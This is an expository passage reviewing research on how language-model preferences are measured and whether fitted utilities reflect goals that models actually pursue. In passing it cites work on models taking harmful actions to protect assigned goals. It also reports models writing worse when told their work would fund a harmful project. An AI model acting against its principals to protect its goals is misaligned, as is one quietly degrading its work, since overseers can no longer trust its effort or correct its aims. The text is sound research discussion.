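Utilities of 0.7 and 0.2 don't show whether a model values hard work for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose a model has absorbed from human writing a liking for hard work that happens to match its usual rewards. It will have the same utilities even if it would go on favouring hard work that led nowhere, as with the pseudo-terminal goals that MacDermott and colleagues described.

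The unrealistic probabilities could rule this out only if they changed what the models believed. But a model that accepted them, and valued hard work only as a means, would have lowered its utility for hard work to match, keeping the loss low. A high loss would then suggest that the model had failed to adjust, like the rats with long training. If the researchers used the new probabilities only in their own calculation, the high loss shows that a good fit isn't automatic, but not what would happen to the models' preferences if their beliefs changed.

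Forced choices may not measure preferences at all. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and some of their results support this. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of the order, and averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities more accurate. They also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them or relabelled the options.

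However, all these variations keep the same basic format. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites several studies in which a model's choice between labelled answers depended on the labels and their order, or differed substantially from what it wrote when it could answer freely. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models are coherent about the economic content of a choice, much like textbook rational agents, but distinguishes this from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features.

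*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared different ways of eliciting preferences. It estimates that a study using only one of them reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the preference profile it is meant to measure. Developing new kinds of questions would help more than asking more of the same kind. The paper also compared Hermes and Llama, two models that share base weights and differ only in their later training. Their preferences agreed less with each other than with those of models built from unrelated weights, so preferences seem to come mainly from later training.

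In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a language model would work for the outcomes it prefers. They created a new link between a means and an end and looked for a change in effort, whereas the usual test cuts an existing link. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to measure seven models' preferences over outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices.

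They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. For each task, a model wrote one piece for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece was better without being shown the promised outcomes.

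If the outcomes the models ranked highly had been goals for them, good writing would have become a means to those goals. But the pieces written for preferred outcomes won only 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have written better, because telling them directly that it was important to perform well raised the win rate to 76.8%, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2%.

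The models may not have believed in the sponsor, in which case the promise gave them no reason to try harder. But when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models wrote worse than when there was no sponsor, and their pieces won only 40.5% of the time. This counts somewhat against that explanation because it suggests that a promised consequence can affect their work, although training to avoid helping with harmful projects might produce the same effect whether or not they believe the promise. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. A utility function fitted to such choices may therefore describe how a model answers questions about outcomes without including anything that it pursues, as a means or as an end.
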